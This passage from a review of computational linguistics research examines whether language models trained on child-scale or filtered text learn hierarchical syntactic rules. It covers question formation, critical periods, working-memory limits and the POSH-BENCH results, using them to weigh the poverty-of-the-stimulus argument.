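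Both methods rely on trees from a separate program, which learned to parse from sentences that linguists had annotated. Intonation and meaning may give children hints about which words form a phrase, but children do not get a complete analysis of every sentence. The trees also give the network facts about English, in addition to a general tendency to look for structure. In the example above, the tree shows which noun is the subject, which is much of what a learner of English agreement has to find out. These experiments therefore show how useful knowledge of phrases is to a learner, but not how a learner could acquire it.

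### A memory that grows

The third approach limits the network's memory. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults because they can take in less at a time, an idea known as the less-is-more hypothesis. If a word or phrase has two pieces, its meaning could be carried by either piece alone or by both together, which makes three possibilities. With six pieces, there are 63. A child who retains only a small stretch of speech has fewer analyses to consider, so they may find the right small parts sooner and can then build on them as their memory grows.

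A transformer has no such limit. Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki imposed one in *Developmentally-plausible working memory shapes a critical period for language acquisition* (2025). They reduced each attention score by a penalty proportional to the distance between the two words, and made the penalty decay exponentially during training.

Suppose that five earlier words would otherwise get equal attention, and that the penalty per word of distance starts at 1 and halves with each pass through the text. The attention then changes as follows:

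| Penalty | 1 word back | 2 back | 3 back | 4 back | 5 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the start) | 64% | 23% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.25 (after two passes) | 31% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.0625 (after four passes) | 23% | 21% | 20% | 19% | 18% |

At first the network can learn little beyond links between neighbouring words, but it can learn longer links as the penalty fades. On tests of syntax, models with a fading penalty outperformed both models without a penalty and models with a constant one. The comparison with a constant penalty matters more for Newport's hypothesis, because it separates the effect of growing memory from that of limited memory alone.

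*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers with a fading memory for earlier words learned language better but were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so limiting a model's memory doesn't make it more human in every respect. Researchers have also used memory-limited models to study why some word orders are more common than others.

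### Do critical periods arise by themselves?

The less-is-more hypothesis is one explanation of the critical period, the stage of childhood in which people learn languages most easily. After this period, people find it harder to learn a second language and are less likely to forget their first. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, whereas Korean-born children adopted in France no longer recognised Korean, even if they were adopted as late as age eight.

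Some researchers attribute this to the maturing brain. Others think that learning itself makes the learner less flexible, as connections settle into a state that suits the first language. If the second group is right, any successful learner, including a language model, should show the same effects.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on pairs of languages. Some models got both languages from the beginning, and others got the second only after the first, with the same amount of text per language. Unlike people, the models that started the second language later did at least as well in it as those that got both from the beginning. Also unlike people, they forgot the first language once its text stopped, however long they had trained on it.

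The researchers then deliberately reduced the models' flexibility. When training switched to the second language, they penalized changes to each weight in proportion to its importance for the first. Both effects now appeared. The models kept more of their first language and learned less of the second. This result is hardly surprising, since the penalty is meant to prevent forgetting.

The first result is more informative because it refutes the strong claim that successful statistical learning always produces a critical period. As Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, it is only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, because people might lose flexibility through experience in a way that transformers don't. It also doesn't favour one innate cause over another. A growing memory and stiffening connections could both make late learning harder, and reproducing the effect with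 one in a model doesn't rule out the other.

### Which bias went in?

The memory penalty is a single formula, so researchers know exactly what they changed, but they know less about the biases it gives the network. Penalizing distance restricts memory, but it also gives the network information about word order and changes which patterns it learns first. Any of these effects could explain better syntax scores.

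The evidence on tree-guided attention is stronger. Guiding attention by random distances or by word order did not help, so the benefit must come from the trees. But the trees give the network much more than a bias towards phrases. A cleaner test of that bias would require the network to build its own trees from plain text.

Meta-learning has the reverse problem, because researchers specify the bias through a sample of languages and can't read it off the resulting weights. They have to infer it from what the network learns easily. McCoy and colleagues did this most thoroughly for syllables, where they found the intended biases and an unplanned limit on length.

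McCoy and Griffiths ran a similar check by leaving out one primitive at a time from meta-training. As expected, networks trained without recursion needed more examples to learn formal languages that require it. Meta-training on recursion may have given the other networks a prior favoring it, but the result is equally consistent with their having learned a mechanism for processing it, which training without recursion would not encourage. The results were less orderly on English, which is unlike the meta-training languages. Leaving out synchrony also hurt performance on recursive sentences, and the networks' tendency to expect a sentence they had just seen, which McCoy and Griffiths had attributed to synchrony, was just as strong without it. They conclude that the method reliably installs the intended bias for languages like those in meta-training, but that its effects on other languages are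 harder to predict.

A learner can score higher on general tests of grammar without having the bias a child would need. Yang and colleagues compared brackets, trees and limited memory, and found that these biases improved performance on general syntax but didn't consistently help with the constructions central to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

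## Ambiguous training data: does the model choose the hierarchical rule?

A network can do well on grammar tests without having learned a hierarchical rule, because linear rules give the same answers for most sentences. To find out which rule a network learns, researchers train it only on examples that fit both rules, then test it on sentences for which the rules give different answers. If it consistently follows one rule, the cause must be the network's own bias or indirect evidence elsewhere in the data.

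### The two standard tasks

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used two tasks that many later researchers have adopted. In question formation, the network turns a statement into a yes/no question. In tense reinflection, it puts a past-tense sentence into the present. "Swam" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out which noun the verb agrees with to choose between "swims" and "swim".

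| | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | The newts do see my yak who does fly → Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | My yak swam → My yak swims |
| Test sentence | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle | My zebra by the yaks swam |
| Hierarchical rule | Move the main clause's auxiliary: "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" | Agree with the subject: "My zebra by the yaks swims" |
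| Linear rule | Move the first auxiliary: "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" | Agree with the most recent noun: "My zebra by the yaks swim" |

In the training statement about newts, "do" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary. The last auxiliary is "does", so the example rules out "move the last auxiliary". In the test statement, a relative clause comes between the main clause's subject and its auxiliary, so the first auxiliary is the wrong one to move.

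In about half of the training examples, the network only has to copy a sentence. Some of these sentences have a relative clause on the subject, so the network is trained on such sentences, but never on their question forms.

For question formation, researchers usually score only the first word of the answer, because networks often make unrelated mistakes later on. "Do" counts as hierarchical and "don't" as linear. Most networks almost always produce one of these two words, so a score near 0 per cent means the network follows the linear rule, and a score near 100 per cent means it follows the hierarchical one.

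### Recurrent networks and parse trees

The same three researchers had first tested question formation in 2018 on recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs and GRUs. These networks showed only limited hierarchical generalisation, although attention and extra syntactic cues in the data helped. In 2020 the researchers trained over 3,500 networks to find out which design choices mattered. The table shows median scores over 100 random seeds for some of these designs.

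| Network | Question formation (%) | Tense reinflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2 | 4 |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5 | 0 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78 | 0 |
| Tree-based GRU, correct parse trees | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-based GRU, trees that always branch to the right | 5 | 7 |

Location-based attention selects positions regardless of their content. It made the GRU appear hierarchical on questions, but the same design always followed the linear rule on tense. A general bias towards hierarchy should have affected both tasks, so something specific to the question task must explain the 78 per cent figure.

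Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs came from a limit on their internal values, which has no obvious connection with grammar. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's values can grow, so it can use one to count words. Counting makes rules about word order easier to learn. When McCoy and colleagues added the GRU's limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, its score on questions rose from 5 to 43 per cent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 per cent.

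Only the tree-based network chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. It combined words into phrases along a parse tree and produced its answer by splitting phrases up again. Like tree-guided attention, it needed a correct parse of every sentence, and with the wrong trees it lost its preference for the hierarchical rule. An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35 per cent on questions and 0 on tense. The tree-based network's preference was soft, since it easily learned the linear rule from examples that clearly supported it.

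McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least when a learner has only text. They added that children may be more inclined than networks to apply what they learn about one construction to another.

### Transformers, with and without earlier reading

Transformers did no better at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers followed the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Coloring the Blank Slate* with small transformers, which moved the correct auxiliary in 7 per cent of English test questions.

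Mueller and colleagues then took four large transformers already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on the ambiguous examples. Three of the four moved the correct auxiliary in 87 to 99 per cent of English test questions. The fourth, mBART, averaged 59 per cent. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, all four scored between 80 and 100 per cent in English.

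These transformers were also much bigger than the ones without earlier training, so the researchers replaced their weights with random ones and trained them on the ambiguous examples alone. None got above 50 per cent in any task, even at its best point during 500 passes through the data. The hierarchical preference therefore came from the text used in the earlier training, not from size alone.

The training text might have contained examples that decide between the rules. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from one model's training data for statements followed or preceded by the matching question. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, none of which decided between the rules, and estimated that all of the model's English training text contained about two decisive pairs. But this estimate greatly understates the direct evidence because the search didn't count questions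 on their own. A question like "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?" supports the hierarchical rule even without the matching statement nearby. The models were also trained on far more language than any child hears.

### Text addressed to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words that North American adults said to children. Both predicted this speech better than a strong statistical baseline and did well on many other grammar tests.

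For the question test, the researchers took statements like "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six candidate questions from each. They put either the first or the main auxiliary at the front, and deleted the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from its original place. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which has the wrong auxiliary at the front. Two of the six candidates follow from rules that refer only to hierarchical structure. Transformers favoured one of these in 27 per cent of cases and LSTMs in 26, less than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The networks still didn't learn the hierarchical rule after further training on turning statements from the same kind of speech into questions.

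The results in *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) seem to contradict this. Mueller and Linzen also trained transformers on about 5 million words of child-directed speech, and then on the artificial ambiguous examples. The transformers needed about a tenth as much child-directed speech as Wikipedia or web text to develop a hierarchical preference.

The second phase of training may explain the difference. Yedetore and colleagues used about 11,000 pairs of statements and questions from real conversations. Mueller and Linzen used 100,000 artificial examples. Half of these were sentences to copy, including many with a relative clause on the subject. Mueller and Linzen's networks may have got much of their evidence for hierarchy from these sentences, and the child-directed speech may only have prepared them to use it.

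Mueller and Linzen also found that, for the same increase in the number of weights, adding layers raised accuracy on the transformation tasks about three to five times as much as making the layers wider. They had expected this because a network with more layers can apply more operations one after another and so build deeper phrase structures.

### The hierarchical rule can arrive late

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that transformers can learn the hierarchical rule without training on any natural text. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on the ambiguous examples for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. The networks soon became almost perfectly accurate on new sentences of the same kinds as those in training. Earlier researchers had stopped training at about that point because there seemed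 to be nothing left to learn.

Accuracy on the decisive sentences kept rising as training continued. At the best depth, average accuracy rose from under 40 per cent to almost 90 on question formation, and from under 50 to almost 80 on tense reinflection. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns a pattern that applies to new data.

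Networks of medium depth did best, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely succeeded. In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, adding layers consistently helped, but those networks were first trained on natural text. The effect of depth on the preference for hierarchy therefore seems to depend on what other data the network is trained on.

Murty and colleagues thought early stopping explained much of the earlier failure. But Mueller and colleagues had trained their large networks from random weights for 500 passes through the data without success. Those networks may have been too deep, but they also had a different training objective.

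### Predicting every word

An objective determines which predictions a network is trained to make. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on the same data. The earlier studies without pretraining had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another writes the question. Murty and colleagues had used ordinary language modelling, in which the network reads the statement and question as one text and predicts every token.

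The two objectives compute the loss over different tokens. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a full stop, a marker indicating that a question should follow, and the question itself, makes 21 tokens. The language modelling loss covers all 21, while the sequence-to-sequence loss covers only the question, tokens 12 to 21, so the network can use the statement but never has to predict it.

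Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers for up to 300,000 steps under each objective. Only language modelling scored consistently high on all five of their tasks, which included German questions and passive sentences. On English question formation it averaged about 76 per cent over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100. No other objective averaged more than 60 per cent on that task at any network size they tried. The best of the others was also the most similar to language modelling, and differed only in that it left the statement out of the loss.

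They also trained GRUs, which likewise learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. So the linear preference researchers had found in recurrent networks was partly due to the objective, and neither trees nor transformers are necessary to learn the hierarchical rule on this task.

Ahuja and colleagues then switched off attention heads in the transformers without changing any weights. After 15,000 steps, one network gave the hierarchical answer on 30 per cent of the test questions. With some of its heads switched off, it did so on 100 per cent. With a different set switched off, it did so on none, although it still handled the familiar kinds of sentence perfectly. The network had learned both rules. The linear rule was detectable from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical rule from about step 9,000, and both remained at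 the end of training. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. When the researchers added 10,000 decisive questions to the training data, the linear rule never formed.

### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues argue that training a network to predict every word can favour the hierarchical rule, even though "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler than a rule that refers to clauses. The network then has to describe whole sentences, and phrases make that description shorter. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had made the same argument about children, and Ahuja and colleagues used Perfors and colleagues' method to test it.

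They wrote grammars for a simplified agreement task and scored each one as a Bayesian learner would, multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives the data. Grammars with fewer symbols and rules have higher priors. A context-free grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. A regular grammar, which builds a sentence word by word from left to right, has to describe it separately for each position. To cover the same number of sentence types, the context-free grammar needed 38 rules and the regular grammar needed 63.

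The table gives the natural logarithm of each probability for a data set with 120 sentence patterns, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". Values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the total for a data set with only 12 patterns.

| Grammar | Simplicity (prior) | Fit | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical rule) | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
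| Regular (linear rule) | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all the patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word type may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the regular grammar fits slightly better, but it is so much more complicated that the context-free grammar is better overall. Transformers trained on sentences with these patterns chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time. Agreeing with the first noun would also give the right main verb, so Ahuja and colleagues scored every verb in the sentence. A model that always agreed with the first noun would get all the verbs right in only 33 per cent of sentences, and the transformers did much better.

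With 12 patterns, the transformers were right about half the time and showed no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues count this as a success for their account because neither rule's grammar has the best total. This is less convincing, because the grammar with the best total allows any word order, and a transformer trained on 50,000 sentences built on 12 patterns is very unlikely to have learned that any order is allowed. Of the two rules' grammars, the context-free one still has the better total, so a learner choosing between them should have preferred the hierarchical rule. The researchers claim only a correlation, and it rests on two data sets.

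### Which sentences are in the data, and luck

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) point out in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the Bayesian account also doesn't explain why networks adopt the hierarchical rule late, or why some never do. They looked for the answer in the sentences that the network only has to copy.

Some of those sentences are centre-embedded, where one clause interrupts another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others are right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". In a right-branching sentence, a verb's subject is usually close by. In a centre-embedded one, the network has to keep track of two subjects and two verbs, and grouping words into phrases is an efficient way to do that.

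Qin and colleagues varied the copied sentences but kept the ambiguous questions the same, and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each version. None of the 50 networks trained without centre-embedded sentences learned the hierarchical rule, but most did when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. The networks had therefore taken a structure they had seen only in statements and extended it to questions, so the standard "ambiguous" data set does contain indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule.

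The variety of syntactic structures also mattered. When the copied sentences were all centre-embedded but used fewer than five structures, the networks memorised those structures and followed no general rule elsewhere. With at least 50 structures, they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. With intermediate numbers, accuracy on the decisive questions fluctuated during training. In another version, 99 per cent of the copied sentences were right-branching, and greater variety among the remaining 1 per cent led networks to adopt the *linear* rule. Variety therefore seems to push a network towards a general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded sentences influences which rule it adopts.

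Mixed data led to the biggest differences between seeds. Networks with stable accuracy ended up at either 0 or 100 per cent, and others kept swinging between the rules. All of them had the same architecture, objective and training text, and all answered the familiar questions perfectly. An average of 75 per cent can therefore include some networks that have learned the hierarchical rule completely and others that have hardly learned it at all.

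Qin and colleagues give the same explanation for why the network learns the hierarchical rule late. Right-branching sentences favour the linear rule and centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical one, so a network trained on both first learns the linear rule and may later switch. When the data favour only one rule, the network learns it without delay. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding that one network can contain both rules.

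### From "transformers generalise linearly" to "it depends"

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that networks trained to form questions seemed in 2018 to learn a linear shortcut, but that by 2025 a more realistic objective had led to the hierarchical rule on the same data. This account is broadly right but overstates how complete the change was, because some recurrent networks already preferred the hierarchical rule for questions in 2020, and many transformers still fail to adopt it consistently.

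The same transformer architecture can favour either rule depending on its training objective, the other sentences in its data and how long it trains. Sometimes the random seed alone makes the difference. A finding that transformers do or don't have a hierarchical bias therefore describes only one combination of these factors.

The successful networks still matter to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument because they found the hierarchical rule without built-in trees or training questions that would settle which rule was right. A bias specific to language therefore isn't strictly necessary to find it. But the argument is that a general-purpose learner couldn't find the rule *reliably*. Nearly all children end up with the same rule, while networks that differ only in their random seed often don't.

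The successful networks also learned from unusual data, with a vocabulary of about 70 words, and made about 24 passes through the same 100,000 examples. In their 2026 review, Yang and colleagues note that most of the positive results come from synthetic sentences like these. The debate about children has focused on how often they hear decisive questions, but Qin and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also count centre-embedded statements. Sentences in the child-directed speech that Yedetore and colleagues used averaged only five words, so most have little room for a relative clause on the subject. If such clauses are as rare there as in Qin and colleagues' mixture with 99 per cent right-branching sentences, we would expect a network to prefer the linear rule.

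## Child-scale input with the decisive sentences removed

Artificial sentences are a poor substitute for what children hear, so researchers have also trained models on natural text after deleting every sentence that contains a given construction. A model that still passes minimal-pair tests for that construction must have learned it from other sentences, so indirect evidence was enough for that learner.

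This reasoning only works if the filter is thorough. The automatic parsers used to find the sentences make mistakes, so researchers usually delete too much rather than too little. The comparison model, trained on the full text, must also have learned the construction. Otherwise deleting the examples can't lower the score, and an unchanged score is no evidence of indirect learning.

Many of these experiments use text from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train language models on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller version. The text includes speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, books, and articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. Speech made up 58 per cent of the 2025 text.

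### A phrase the models never saw

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 such phrases in the 11.5 million utterances of the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They trained transformers on the corpus with and without these phrases, adding other sentences to the filtered version so that all models saw the same number of tokens.

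To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model that guessed would pass 6.25 per cent of the items. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47 per cent. Direct examples helped, but the models learned much of the pattern without them.

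Misra and Mahowald then deleted related patterns as well, to find which sentences were responsible. "A few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go" both treat a plural measurement as a single unit. Without sentences like these, the models assigned the unseen phrases a probability 36.5 per cent lower on average. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look much more like the unseen phrases. Deleting a large amount of random text also had less effect than deleting the measurement sentences.

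The models also benefited from a cruder pattern in their training text, where adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do. This favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When the researchers deleted enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common in that position, the models' scores for the unseen phrases fell substantially. Some of their apparent knowledge of the construction may therefore be knowledge of which words usually follow "a". That can't be the whole explanation, because models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0 per cent on the test.

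The models also generalised better when the examples they did see contained many different adjectives and nouns. Qin and colleagues' networks likewise needed variety before they adopted a general rule.

### Fifteen filters

A result from one construction may not hold for others. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, wrote filters for 15 constructions. One filter deletes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model can still learn about prepositional phrases from objects, and about agreement from simpler subjects. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on about 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia text, with five seeds per architecture for each filter and for the full corpus, for a total of 160 models.

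On the BLiMP pairs that matched the filter, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The difference between the two isn't significant, even though the transformers were much better at predicting text. Some of the individual drops were far larger:

| Test sentence | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" (not "don't") | −7.9 | −23.2 |
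| "Only Bill would ever complain" (not "Even Bill") | −29.3 | −6.9 |

The small average drop understates the importance of direct evidence. Both kinds of model always preferred sentences like "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" to versions with "herself", before and after filtering. But the average difference in log probability between the two versions shrank from 8.3 to less than 5. The models became less certain, and their accuracy stayed the same only because they had started with a wide margin.

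The average also includes constructions that the models had hardly learned even from the full text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained transformers in nearly the same way. Trained on the full text, these models scored 55 per cent on pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", and only 31 per cent on pairs like "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join". A small drop from such a score isn't evidence that the model learned the construction indirectly.

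Dai and colleagues also identified the sentences that supply the indirect evidence. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's preferences would change if one training sentence were given slightly more weight. For each of the 15 constructions, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter would have left in, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained new models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 44 points more (median about 12) than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than deleting the influential sentences.

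Many of the influential sentences contain part of the construction. One test pair begins "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" and ends in "themselves" or "itself". One influential sentence for this pair was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which links subject and pronoun in the same way but has no relative clause between them. For the 11 constructions where the researchers could measure the match rate, influential sentences matched the structure their filters detect at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

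This is good evidence that ordinary text contains indirect evidence in a recognisable form. It is weaker evidence about children, because the text came from Wikipedia. The largest drops also tended to occur for constructions the models had barely learned. For these, deleting sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences among BLiMP's formulaic test sentences.

### A preference without examples

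Grammar also includes preferences between two acceptable forms. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", a choice known as the dative alternation. They tend to put the shorter phrase first, so they say "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" and avoid putting "it" at the end.

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained transformers on 88 million words of BabyLM text and measured the correlation between the models' choices and the lengths of the two phrases. A negative correlation means that a model tends to put the shorter phrase first.

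| Dative sentences in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Each one given in both orders | −0.33 |
| All deleted | −0.24 |
| All deleted, along with similar constructions | −0.22 |
| All in the opposite order | 0.03 |

More than half of the correlation remained in models that had seen no dative sentences. Reversed examples cancelled the preference for putting the shorter phrase first but did not create the opposite preference.

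Yao and colleagues suspected that the remaining preference came from English word order in general. They took the text without datives or similar constructions and rearranged the phrases in every sentence by length. Models trained on text with shorter phrases first also put the shorter phrase first in datives. This preference weakened when the order was random, and reversed when longer phrases came first and the main word of each phrase came last. A general tendency in word order can therefore produce a preference in a construction the model has never seen. The researchers found that the preference for mentioning people and animals before things was less general and depended on the verb.

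### The four constructions in POSH-BENCH

Most of these constructions play little part in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Yang and colleagues built a test called POSH-BENCH for four that do.

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
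| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of, such as the clause "after seeing Jack". Binding concerns which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The last pair is about contraction. "Who do you want to laugh?" is grammatical, but "want to" can't become "wanna" when the question is about who should laugh.

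The test has nine subtypes with 500 pairs each. The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models (which predict each word from the previous four) on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of text. They used three random seeds for each neural network. In the child-scale datasets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple written English.

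At each size up to 50 million words, the researchers used three kinds of text. For the filtered version, they deleted questions with a relative clause on the subject. They also deleted sentences in which a word like "herself" came after at least two nouns or pronouns. These made up only 0.067 per cent of all sentences. For the unfiltered version, they put such sentences back at their natural rate. The third kind was Wikipedia text with the same number of words. At 100 million words, they used only unfiltered and Wikipedia text. They had no comparable sentences to delete for islands and "wanna", so the filter tests the role of direct evidence only for questions and binding.

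### Results for each construction

These are the transformers' scores, in per cent of pairs correct. Guessing would give 50.

| Training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million, filtered | 55.7 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| 10 million, unfiltered | 55.0 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| 10 million, Wikipedia | 61.0 | 68.0 | 45.7 | 25.6 |
| 30 million, filtered | 54.7 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
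| 30 million, unfiltered | 53.3 | 78.9 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| 30 million, Wikipedia | 59.2 | 76.1 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
| 50 million, filtered | 53.8 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| 50 million, unfiltered | 54.1 | 76.2 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| 50 million, Wikipedia | 58.7 | 75.7 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| 100 million, unfiltered | 51.9 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| 100 million, Wikipedia | 60.4 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 65.7 |

Models trained on 100 million words of child-scale text scored an average of 74.7 per cent across the four constructions, but they failed on questions. More child-scale text didn't help them with questions, and removing the decisive questions made almost no difference. The models hadn't learned the rule even with those questions in the text, so the small effect of removing them isn't evidence that the models can learn it indirectly.

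Transformers scored better on questions with Wikipedia than with child-scale text at every size Yang and colleagues tested, although they write that child-scale text worked better. Wikipedia sentences averaged 23 words, compared with seven to nine in the child-scale text, so they have more room for relative clauses. That fits Qin and colleagues' finding that networks learn the hierarchical rule from statements in which one clause interrupts another.

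Binding improved with more text, but the 73.1 per cent at 100 million words averages two very different scores. The models got 91.1 per cent on pairs that test whether "herself" refers to a noun in its own clause. They got only 55.1 per cent on pairs that also require them to distinguish the subject from a noun inside it, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". A model that matched "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun would get a similar result. It would be right on the first kind of pair but on only about half of the second, because the nearest noun is the correct "dad" in that example but the incorrect "girl" in a sentence like "The woman said the man who likes the girl admires himself". The binding score is therefore weak evidence that the models learned a hierarchical rule.

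The island scores look better. At 100 million words of child-scale text, the models scored 94.3 per cent on clauses like "after seeing Jack", 84.9 per cent on clauses introduced by words like "whether", and 65.4 per cent on nouns with a relative clause, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?". But 5-gram models trained on the filtered text scored 72 to 83 per cent on the first type and about 75 per cent on the second, so a model can get many of these pairs right from short word sequences alone. Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues used stricter tests in a 2025 study of filler-gap dependencies, and Yang and colleagues report that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed on the first two types of island.

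The "wanna" scores depended mostly on whether the training text contained the word, which is very rare in Wikipedia. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored only 43.6 per cent. 5-gram models trained on the filtered text scored 75 to 80 per cent, so success on these pairs doesn't require a rule about phrases either. The researchers know of only one other study of the contraction, in which Kangsan Noh and Sanghoun Song asked in 2026 whether BabyLM models can learn it without a bias specific to language.

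Direct evidence had no consistent effect across all four constructions. Filtering seemed to help transformers and hurt LSTMs on "wanna", although the filter didn't target that construction. This difference seems more likely to be due to chance, since the transformers' "wanna" scores on child-scale text had standard deviations of up to 14 points across seeds. The researchers suggest instead that deleting so many questions made those with "wanna" more prominent, but they deleted less than 0.3 per cent of sentences.

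The benefit of child-like text may also be narrow. Francesca Padovani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language addressed to children doesn't consistently improve how models learn syntax. They used only speech to children and tested subject–verb agreement, whereas POSH-BENCH uses more varied text and tests other constructions.

### How children do

Yang and colleagues collected children's scores from earlier experiments. The last two columns show their transformers' scores on the matching pairs after training on unfiltered text.

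| Construction | Younger children | Older children | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands: "after seeing Jack" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 69.8% | 94.3% |
| Islands: noun with a relative clause | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) | 43.3% | 65.4% |
| Yes/no questions | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) | 55.0% | 51.9% |
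| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 53.4% | 73.1% |

The researchers warn against comparing these numbers directly. The children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only had to give one of two sentences a higher probability. A child can fail to produce a correct question in several ways, so the children's 38 per cent is not meaningfully worse than the models' 55 per cent.

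The changes over time are easier to compare. In three of the four rows, children improve sharply within about two years. The models improve more slowly in these rows or, for questions, not at all, even after training on more words than a five-year-old has heard. The models seem to keep up only on the first type of island.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the claim that learners need innate syntax to make these generalisations, but that learning as efficiently as children requires other biases. The first conclusion is too strong for questions, the best-known example in the debate. Their results on questions show only that three common kinds of learner don't acquire the rule from this text, and another general-purpose learner might still do so.

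### Three biases on the same test

The researchers then tried to close the gap with biases that had helped in earlier work. They trained a small transformer on 10 million words of the child-scale text and compared it with versions that had one of three additions:

- a first phase of 2,000 steps on crossing brackets
- attention guided by dependency trees
- a penalty on distant words that faded during training, to imitate a growing memory

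They also combined the brackets with the fading penalty. Each version had three seeds.

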